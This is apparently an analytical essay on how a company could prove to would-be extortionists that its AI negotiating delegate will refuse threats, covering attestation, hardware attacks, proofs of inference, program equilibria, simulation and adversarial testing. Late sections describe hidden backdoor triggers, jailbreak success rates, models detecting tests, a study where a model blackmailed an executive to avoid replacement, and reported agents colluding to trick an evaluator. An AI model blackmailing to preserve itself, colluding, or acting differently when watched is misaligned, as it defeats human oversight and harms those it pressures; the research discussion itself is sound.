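*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, covers three of the six parts. Just before an agent runs, a monitor compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the agent if any differ. But the monitor runs in the same process as the agent and signs nothing, so an outsider would have to trust its result without proof. It also doesn't recheck other agents that the request reaches later, so a delegate could pass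 every check and then hand the threatener's demand to an assistant that nobody had examined.

A company facing threats has to show which system is answering and also that no other system can pay quickly, because a threatener doesn't care who pays. The simplest way to show the latter is to give the verified system the only key to the account. Ordinary identity checks don't have to solve this problem, because a customer who can't verify a shop's agent can shop elsewhere, which gives the shop a reason to keep using the agent it described.

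### Published hashes

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The company hashes its weights, instructions, code and tool list, and publishes the hashes. Anyone who later receives the files can hash them and compare the results with the published ones.

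This takes only minutes, even for the largest models. It proves that the company had settled on those files by the date of publication, but the counterparty must still take the company's word that any server is running them.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) puts a hash of this kind in an agent's identity document, along with the method each part of the agent will use to prove its work. It considers cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and having other parties repeat the computation, and concludes that none of these is enough on its own for today's agents, most of which rent their model through an online service.

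### Credentials and payment mandates

An agent credential is a statement, signed by the principal or a registry, that a particular agent may act for a particular principal within certain limits. The counterparty checks the signature and asks the issuer whether the credential is still valid. The counterparty has to trust the issuer and whoever guards the signing key.

Payment mandates apply the same idea to a purchase. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a customer signs either an exact basket of goods or a set of conditions under which the agent may buy later. The merchant can then show that the customer authorised the payment.

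Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a stricter system that their company, ChainIT, is developing. The agent can propose a payment but has no power to make one. For each payment, the system computes a hash of the payer, payee, amount and other details, reserves the amount from the agent's budget, and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. If someone changes the payee after approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails.

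All this proves that the delegate has authority to act, which is close to the opposite of the proof a refusal policy needs. A threatener that sees a mandate for 5,000 learns that the delegate may pay 5,000, but not whether it will refuse. A low limit is more useful, because it caps what the delegate can concede under that mandate. But in ChainIT's design, a payment to a new payee or above the limit goes to a person who can approve it, and a threatener would want to reach that person.

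### Tests for a substituted model

A counterparty can also try to recognise the model from its replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts many times to an online service and to a trusted copy of the model. They measured how much the replies differed, then estimated how often chance alone would produce such a difference. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies with a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

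The test requires no cooperation from the company and little money, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the model. It also works best when the substitution is frequent. If the company uses another model for one message in 1,000, then 100 test messages have less than a 10% chance of meeting it even once. A company that changes models only when someone threatens it would pass every routine test. (Testing with invented threats helps only if the delegate can't tell them from real ones.)

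Tests become much more sensitive if the service sends a little extra data. As a model computes a reply, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the service can compress into a fingerprint. Someone with the same weights can repeat the computation and compare fingerprints. According to MATS, a research training programme, one such method, from *DiFR* (2025), needed only two words or word fragments of output to detect that a service had compressed its model to 4-bit numbers. Given one reply from the original model and one from the compressed model, the test would rank the second as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

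These methods allow for small differences because repeating the computation rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A rounding difference can change one word of a reply, and every later word depends on that one. When Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times in September 2025, with random sampling switched off, it got 80 different replies.

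Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next* that fingerprints work when the checker has the model's weights, the full text the model received and the random seed used to choose its words. Customers of a closed model have none of these. A company that wants counterparties to use this method therefore needs an open model and has to reveal the delegate's instructions.

### Remote attestation

Secure hardware can show which program a server is running without anyone having to recognise it from its output. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter:

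1. The developer publishes the code of a wrapper program that contains the filter and handles everything going into or out of the agent.
2. The hardware loads the wrapper into an enclave and records a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper.
4. A user sends a message. The agent answers through the filter, and the wrapper hashes the message and the reply together.
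5. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and this second hash.
6. The user computes the measurement from the published code, compares both hashes and checks the signature against the hardware provider's public key.

Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the report in 100, and the reply in another 100. The checks detected every change.

On Amazon's Nitro hardware, the method took 98 milliseconds to produce a report and 5 milliseconds to check it. Running the agent and filter inside the enclave made them 25–38% slower. The enclave also needed a larger server, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent.

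An action gate suits this method well because the counterparty can confirm that the gate is running without learning anything about the model behind it. But the agent in step 3 is loaded after the measurement, so the report doesn't identify it. If the agent includes code that can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the gate. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only instructions, not code, at that point. To identify the instructions too, a company could have the wrapper hash them on loading and add the hash to the report.

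A principal also needs to show which tools its delegate may use. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an agent can silently acquire new tools even when secure hardware has verified it, and proposes certificates that also list its permitted tools.

Attestation did not cover the model in Jin and colleagues' experiment, because the agent used GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's servers. The wrapper can check that it has reached OpenAI's real server, but the user has to trust OpenAI about which model answers. A company that needs to identify the weights can run an open model on an AI chip that produces its own signed reports, such as Nvidia's H100. The wrapper checks the chip's report, hashes the weights and sends them to the chip in encrypted form. In a 2024 benchmark, the H100's protected mode slowed typical requests by less than 7% and had almost no effect on a model with 70 billion parameters.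 Song objects that this approach ties the proof to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### Attacks on secure hardware

The counterparty has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that showed how much depends on trusting whoever has physical access. Each attack places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM board cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

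TEE.fail exploits how recent Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form, so someone watching the memory traffic can gradually work out secrets. The researchers recovered the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. With that key they could sign a report for software that wasn't in an enclave, and the report passed Intel's checks. They showed that the stolen keys also undermine attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

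Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Nvidia's attestation for the H100 also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

That may be reasonable when a customer is protecting its data from remote hackers. It is a serious weakness for a refusal policy, because the principal has a motive to cheat and may own the server. Suppose a threatener is 96% sure of each of the other three things it must believe, but thinks one company in ten would tamper with its own hardware. It is then only 80% sure that the refusal will hold, which is below the 83% threshold, so demanding 100 becomes profitable again.

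The company can remedy this by renting its server from a large cloud provider, whose staff would have to take part in any physical attack. Jin and colleagues relied on Amazon in this way. The counterparty must then believe that the provider wouldn't risk its business to help one customer pay an extortionist, which seems fairly safe to assume when the demand is for 100.

### Servers that outsiders can check

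Some companies already let outsiders verify the software on their AI servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Before sending a request, the phone checks a signed report from the server and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. Researchers can download the software and run it on their own computers. Meta's Private Processing, which does similar work for WhatsApp, also has the phone compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's software with a record kept by a third party.

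Both systems exist to keep users' data private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on confidential inference that has the same aim and is also meant to protect the model's weights. In each case the person checking can withhold something if the check fails, whereas a threatener has nothing it needs to withhold. The public log is still useful against threats because it deals with update rights. Apple can change its software whenever it likes, but not secretly. A company could use such a log to give the public notice that goes with a 30-day delay on changing its gate.

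### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without relying on any chip maker. Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that its researchers tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. In outline, proofs of this kind work as follows:

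1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that fixes them and, in FlashProve, also hides them.
2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so that every rounding step has one correct result.
3. It runs the request and records the intermediate numbers.
4. It commits to those numbers and proves that each step follows from the one before.
5. The counterparty checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

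Random spot checks can expose arithmetic errors much more quickly than repeating the whole computation. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where A, B and C are each a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Redoing this the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this check that don't require the checker to have the model's weights.

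*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another such system. For speed, Sable does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. An attacker could therefore try a false total that is wrong by exactly that prime, which would leave the same remainder and pass the check. To prevent this, Sable also proves limits on the size of each number, so that no total can grow large enough to wrap round.

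The table gives the published costs. The figures for the older zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), those for FlashProve from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for the company Attestable from noze. Nobody has independently verified Attestable's figures.

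| System | Model | Speed of proving | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | – | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 17 billion | 110 tokens a second | 19 MB | 17–21 s |

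FlashProve gets its speed from processing requests in batches. *Maverick* (2026), an unrelated project despite its name, cites 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token (a word or part of a word) after a 1,024-token prompt. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model. Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and cost about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request. Across published systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

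The counterparty now has to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, instead of the company or a chip maker. FlashProve includes a Lean proof that its protocol is secure, but that proof doesn't automatically cover the fast checking program most people would use.

The proofs also leave out things that matter in a negotiation. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, which is shorter than many contracts, and by default each proof covers only the next token. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but its looser test accepts some tokens other than the model's first choice. Solberg notes that a reply cut short also passes as complete, so "We will pay nothing" could arrive as "We will pay" with a valid proof. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops. It also takes the random seed from the customer, which prevents anyone from rerunning the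 model until it agrees to pay. But Sable's proofs leak information about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so it suits only open models.

Whole-number arithmetic also changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and scores 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. So a company has to run the whole-number version rather than attach proofs to its usual software later, and it has to use that version in any tests of how the delegate responds to threats.

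### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

Proving only part of the computation saves time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that commits to the whole computation and then proves a few of the model's layers, the stages each token passes through. It reports a single run, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. That model has 80 layers, so if one had been altered, checking 8 at random would give a 10% chance of finding it.

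Song's system, described in a single-author preprint independent of Anthropic, also uses samples. It deals with two of FlashProve's problems by checking the ordinary software that companies already use, allowing for rounding, and by including hidden instructions as well as weights in its commitment. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took 450 seconds.

By default, though, it is guaranteed to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation, by cost, or half of the tokens in the reply are wrong. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that quietly use a cheaper model, and says that the system does not protect against small changes to a reply. But changing "no" to "yes" in a 200-word message could concede everything the policy was meant to protect. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive and still miss that change.

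### Between the proof and the threat

A proof of inference covers a reply the delegate has already given, but the threatener wants to know about a future one. The company could prove that the published model produced a hundred polite replies, then use another model for the next. It can close this gap by having the gate release money only when a request comes with a proof that the published model produced it. A substitute model could then still reply to the threatener, but it couldn't make a payment. The delay of 92.5 seconds and cost of 6 cents hardly matter for a payment of 100. The published model might still agree to pay, since the proof shows only that the computation was correct.

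Attestation has a similar gap, because a report describes the software as it was when measured, and what the delegate has since read or stored can change its behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites an argument that practical attestation must cover what a program does while it runs, as well as how it started. The paper's own system, AEGIS, checks an agent's observed actions against limits derived from the agent's assigned job.

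*Binding Agent ID* (2025) protects the delegate's memory with a chain of hashes. Each turn's proof includes the model's reply, the tool the agent used, and hashes of the agent's memory before and after the turn. If someone inserts a note about a director's approval between two turns, the hashes no longer match. For a rented model, the proof also shows that the reply came from the named service, but not which model the service ran.

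### Checking a delegate before a negotiation

Suppose a counterparty is about to negotiate with the company in the running example and wonders whether a threat would work. The company runs its gate, its delegate and an open model on a server with secure hardware, which it rents from a cloud provider. The gate holds the key to the company's account.

| Message | What the counterparty may conclude | What may still be wrong |
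|---|---|---|
| 1. The counterparty sends a random number and asks for evidence | Nothing yet | Everything |
| 2. The delegate sends a list of hashes for all its parts, signed by the company, and a link to the files | The company has described a definite system and can't later deny it | The server may be running something else |
| 3. The delegate sends its credential | It may negotiate for the company, within stated limits | It may use that authority to give in |
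| 4. The delegate sends the hardware's signed report, which contains the measurement, the hashes of the model and instructions, the random number and a new public key | A server was running the listed software after message 1, and that software holds the matching private key | Someone may have tampered with the server, or may change the software later |
| 5. The bank confirms in writing that it accepts orders for the account only from the gate's key, and that changing this takes 30 days | No other system can pay from this account for a month | The company may have other accounts |
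| 6. Each message in the negotiation carries a signature made with the new key and a hash of the conversation so far | The same software is still answering, and nobody has altered or removed an earlier message | The software may misjudge a threat |

The random number in message 1 stops the company from sending a report made before it changed the software. The new key in message 4 stops it from getting a genuine report from one server and answering from another. At the speeds Jin and colleagues measured, producing and checking the report takes about a tenth of a second, so messages 1 to 4 need not delay the negotiation. The counterparty can look up the bank's confirmation beforehand.

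If the company panics after message 4 and replaces the delegate with a more pliable one, the new delegate's first message fails the check because it doesn't have the private key. A threatener might welcome this, since it suggests that the company wants to give in. But the gate rejects orders from the new delegate, and the bank accepts orders only from the gate.

Message 5 therefore matters most to a threatener, and it is the only one that has nothing to do with AI. An ordinary bank may be unwilling to send it, but an escrow holder could give the same assurance. If the company keeps its money in a smart contract, the counterparty can look up on the blockchain which key controls it.

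## Show how that system will behave when threatened

A counterparty can learn from a proof of identity which model and instructions it is dealing with, but not what that system will do when someone demands 100. If an action gate controls the money, the counterparty can find out by reading the gate's rules. It still has to predict the model's behavior if the company has no gate, or if the concession is one that no gate can block, such as silence or a missed deadline. It can try to make that prediction by reading the system, running a copy of it, or testing it.

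### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have worked out what can happen when players read each other's code. Their usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1.

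In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to me, cooperate; otherwise defect." The texts match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

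Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could bring about, provided each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the running example, the threatener can guarantee itself 0 by making no demand. The company can't guarantee itself better than −300, because the threatener could attack no matter what the company does. The programs can therefore sustain an outcome with no demands, but also one in which the company always pays 100. Readable code makes a refusal to pay believable, but it does the same for a threat to attack anyone who doesn't pay.

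The matching test is also fragile. If one player adds a comment to its program, the texts differ and both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python.

A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one no longer than a set limit. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if the limit is long enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a proof system can prove that "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P. Here P is "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would lead both programs to cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove P, and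 both programs find the proof.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler program. It cooperates with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. It can find this out by running the other program, which may in turn run the first, and so on. If both programs work this way, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last one cooperates and the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time.

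Simulation gets harder with more players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program facing two others has to simulate both. If each program has a 5% chance of not simulating the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number grows without limit. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that, with two players, the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, so the players don't have to agree on a method in advance.

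A policy of refusing every threat doesn't need anything this clever. The delegate refuses regardless of what the threatener's program contains, so only the threatener has to read the other side's code. Reading the delegate's code would take about a minute if it were ten lines long.

### Why the results do not carry over to neural networks

A proof-based program must be able to analyse its opponent, but a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* says that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Simulation still works because it only requires running the network.

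Even ordinary programs have proved hard to analyse when an opponent wrote them. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the idea of AI systems checking each other's source code dates from when people expected advanced AI to have an elegant design. Systems produced by large-scale training may stay as opaque to each other as human brains are. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still can't explain most of its behaviour. Leskelä adds that being able to interpret some of an agent's decisions isn't enough to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially when the agent is more capable than whoever is interpreting it and has reason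 to mislead them.

More capable systems might one day redesign themselves to be readable. But Leskelä notes that a system could first secretly change something in its surroundings, and a later inspection of the system wouldn't reveal that change. She also suggests an arbitrator with far more computing power, which would examine the parties and vouch for their commitments. Several parties would build it together so that none could bias it. The arbitrator would have to use fewer resources than the parties gained from being believed, and she is unsure that it would.

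A threatener doesn't need complete transparency, however. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that receive only a set of probabilities about which program they face. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, better information increased the amount of cooperation that could last. (They regard this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude.)

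Likewise, to deter threats, a principal only has to show that its delegate belongs to a group that refuses often enough. Suppose a threatener can find out only that the delegate uses a certain family of models, and 70% of such delegates refuse. It will make its demand, since 70% is below the threshold of 83%, even if this delegate would never pay. If it can also verify the delegate's instructions, and 95% of delegates with that model family and those instructions refuse, it won't threaten any of them.

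### Language models as readers

Language models can now predict what some programs will do by reading their source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It still scored 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings, so it was following the logic and not just recognising labels. Models did worse on strategies that used chance.

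Like an inspection report, a prediction of refusal from a reader that accurate would deter the threatener in the running example if half of all delegates refuse, but not if only one in five does. Newer models probably read code more accurately. But the 239 strategies were short programs written by people who weren't trying to fool a reader, as a principal with a weak delegate would be.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent rewrote its program after seeing the opponent's last version. Some agents had instructions to deceive where it helped, and only these regularly wrote feints, meaning code that seemed mainly designed to mislead the opponent. Even so, they didn't do much better than their opponents. After the first round, the programs also relied less on reading the opponent's code and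 more on how the opponent had played.

Glass replaced the code with plain English. In his game, each strategy is a short document, and one player decides whether to share a sum of money with another or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and applies the deciding player's strategy. Of nine strategies, four kept all the money when paired with the one that promised to share with everybody, and eight did when paired with the one that never shared. Strategies that shared only with cooperative partners did best.

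A principal could publish its delegate's instructions in the same way, and a threatener could have a model read them. Glass points out that such a reader tolerates differences in wording that would defeat a proof, but sometimes misjudges a strategy. The bigger difficulty is that a threatener mainly doubts whether the delegate will act as its instructions suggest. Glass's results don't address that doubt, because in his work the model that reads the documents also makes the decision, so a strategy is always carried out as the reader understands it.

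### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations. They can already find things that people would miss if they only talked to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

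Those teams knew they were looking for something odd. A threatener wants to know that there is nothing to find, and current methods can't show that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a Claude model reached particular answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Seeing a model recognise a threat and then prepare a refusal is useful evidence about that one prompt.

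### Triggers that nobody can find

Someone may also have deliberately hidden a weakness in the model. For example, the delegate might refuse every demand unless the message contains a secret phrase, in which case it gives in. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant such a trigger so that nobody else can feasibly find it.

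The first uses digital signatures and works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that checks whether one part of an input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model changes its answer. Producing a valid signature requires the trainer's secret key, so an outsider who can only send inputs will never find one that the altered model answers differently from the original. An outsider who reads the code could notice the signature checker.

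The second survives even a full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The trainer draws the first layer's numbers from a distribution with a slight hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

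Language models don't work like that, so the second proof doesn't cover them. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later came closer by building triggers into transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even someone with all the weights can't work out an input that sets these triggers off. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to cancel a trigger's effect without finding it, by combining the model's answers to many randomly altered inputs. The guarantees hold only for tasks with a simple mathematical structure, so they don't cover deciding whether to pay an extortionist.

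A trigger would give a principal a secret way to change its mind. The company could prove which model it runs, let anyone test it, and still have a director send the trigger phrase when a threat arrives. A threatener should therefore ask who trained the model. If the company uses an unmodified open model from an unrelated developer, the company could not have planted a trigger, although the developer could have. An action gate also helps, because the phrase would change only which actions the delegate requests, not which ones the gate allows.

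### Paying to run a copy

Others can run the model to see what it will do, instead of having to understand how it works. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI invest it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without more information, she keeps her money and neither side earns anything.

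The company then shares the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can have a programmer run it to see what it will do. If she always did so, the company would always cooperate. But then she could save the fee by trusting the company blindly, which would tempt it to cheat. Neither can gain by changing strategy when the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice runs the code five times out of six. Trusting blindly would earn her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 thousand dollars on average, and running the code earns her the same, 0.93 × 25 − 7. The company earns 25 thousand if it cooperates, and the same on average if it cheats, since it gets 150 thousand the one time in six that Alice doesn't run the code.

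Both sides are therefore much better off than without the copy. A lower fee wouldn't make Alice check more often, but the company would cheat less. At a fee of $1,000, it would cheat 1% of the time. In a second equilibrium, the company usually cheats and Alice walks away without checking.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation that takes few resources helps both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. But if one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Both players can lose when cooperation depends on a secret. For example, two people might consider starting a business together, with one of them picking the password for the savings account. If the other can simulate that choice and steal the money, they never start the business. A copy of a company's delegate might also reveal the highest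 price the company would accept in an honest negotiation.

When the threatener demands 100, the effect depends on how many delegates refuse. Suppose the threatener can spend 5 to run a perfect copy of any delegate, and then threatens only those that would pay.

| Share of delegates that refuse | Threatener's average profit from demanding without a copy | With a copy | What the copy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
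| 50% | 40 | 45 | Firm companies are no longer attacked |
| 80% | 4 | 15 | Firm companies are no longer attacked |
| 90% | −8, so it makes no demand | 5 | Yielding companies now receive demands |
| 97% | −16.4, so it makes no demand | −2, so it makes no demand | Nothing |

Letting threateners test copies of the AI delegates helps companies that would refuse threats, if threateners would otherwise make threats without first checking how a company would respond. These companies lose 300 each time they refuse a threatener who didn't foresee it. Companies that would give in can only lose, because the copies let the threatener identify them.

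Kovařík and colleagues reach a related conclusion about a class of games that includes a Threat Game. These games usually have one equilibrium that favours the simulator and another that favours the other player. If simulating takes so little effort that the simulator always does it, the equilibrium that favours the simulator disappears. So a threatener that always simulates loses its advantage. But they assume that the simulator then does whatever is best for itself, so it never carries out a threat when it would do better not to. A threatener that has already bound itself to attack doesn't fit this assumption.

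### Delegates that act at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run of a copy may not match the real reply. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that can learn only the probabilities, and the outcome is much worse. In a similar investment game, the owner lowers the AI's cooperation rate to 83.3%, the lowest rate at which an investor who has already paid for the simulation still finds it worthwhile to trust the AI. She can then no longer recover the cost of the simulation, so she stops simulating, and the owner has no reason to cooperate at all.

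They prove that this kind of simulation can't help both players in a game where the simulated agent sees the other's move before acting, as a threatened delegate does. The company could set its delegate to refuse 84% of the time, just above the threshold, so that it sometimes escapes an attack by paying. A threatener that paid to simulate the delegate would never find a target worth threatening, so it would stop paying for simulations. The company could then lower the refusal rate again.

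The argument assumes that simulating always costs something. The company could cover that cost, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that the simulator would still be tempted to save effort. A better remedy is to remove the randomness where it matters, for example with a gate that never releases money to a new payee and so has no refusal rate to adjust.

Any copy must also be the same as the system that answers the real threat, which the identity proofs are meant to show, and it must not be able to tell that it is a copy.

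### Seventeen refusals

A threatener that can't run a perfect simulation of the delegate can send it invented threats and count the refusals. In the running example, 17 refusals in 17 trials are enough to rule out a concession rate of one in six or more with 95% confidence, because a delegate that conceded one time in six would refuse all 17 threats with a probability of only (5/6)^17, or about 4.5%. If the delegate concedes once, the threatener needs 27 trials in all to rule out the same rate.

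| Threatener | Highest concession rate that still deters it | Refusals in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| The running example | 16.7% | 17 |
| Pays 10, can drop a refused threat for free | 10% | 29 |
| Expects to come back for two more payments | 6.25% | 47 |
| Can repeat a successful threat on 1,000 identical delegates | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

Software that can answer thousands of messages an hour can reach even the last figure. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real threat.

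Seventeen runs of the same message are not independent trials of how the delegate handles threats, and if the model always gives the same answer, they amount to one trial. Copies of the delegate might also communicate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

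Refusals in one setting also don't show much about another. *When Agents Lie* found that the same model kept its commitments in some games and broke nearly all of them in others. It also found that some models treated an announcement as binding and others as mere talk, and that this difference affected their earnings from the first round to the last. A delegate might refuse every threat to a website and still give in when someone threatens to publish an employee's medical records. The trials should therefore vary the kind of harm, the size of the demand, the deadline and the story behind the threat. Real threats the company has received would be a good source of test cases.

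### Messages designed to break the policy

A real threatener looks for a message that works rather than choosing one at random, so a low average concession rate is little protection. If each new wording has a 1% chance of success, a threatener that can try 300 of them in private has a 95% chance of finding one that succeeds.

Attackers have been very good at making AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which people tried to do this to 22 agents. Over 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, about 3%, and most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 published defences against such attacks. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but attacks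 adapted to each defence succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

These attackers wanted forbidden text or actions and weren't making threats, so the figures don't show how often a delegate gives in to threats. They do suggest that a counterparty should measure how often the delegate gives in to ordinary threats separately from how many attempts a skilled attacker needs before it gives in once. The first measure predicts how the delegate will respond to careless threateners, while the second matters more for a delegate with many identical copies.

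It also matters who runs the trials. If the counterparty ran seventeen supervised trials with threats it chose, it would get good evidence of how the delegate behaves. If each threat had a 1% chance of working, it would have only a 16% chance of finding one that did. If it were given a copy of the delegate to keep, it could search for such a threat for as long as it liked.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

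The third obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

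This matters only if models behave differently when they notice a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a staged office where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that its belief caused the difference, because the model may have written whatever suited the choice it was about to make. The model was also making a threat rather than receiving one. But a delegate that gave in to threats at the same rates would refuse 93.5% of them in tests, well above the threshold, and only about 45% in reality.

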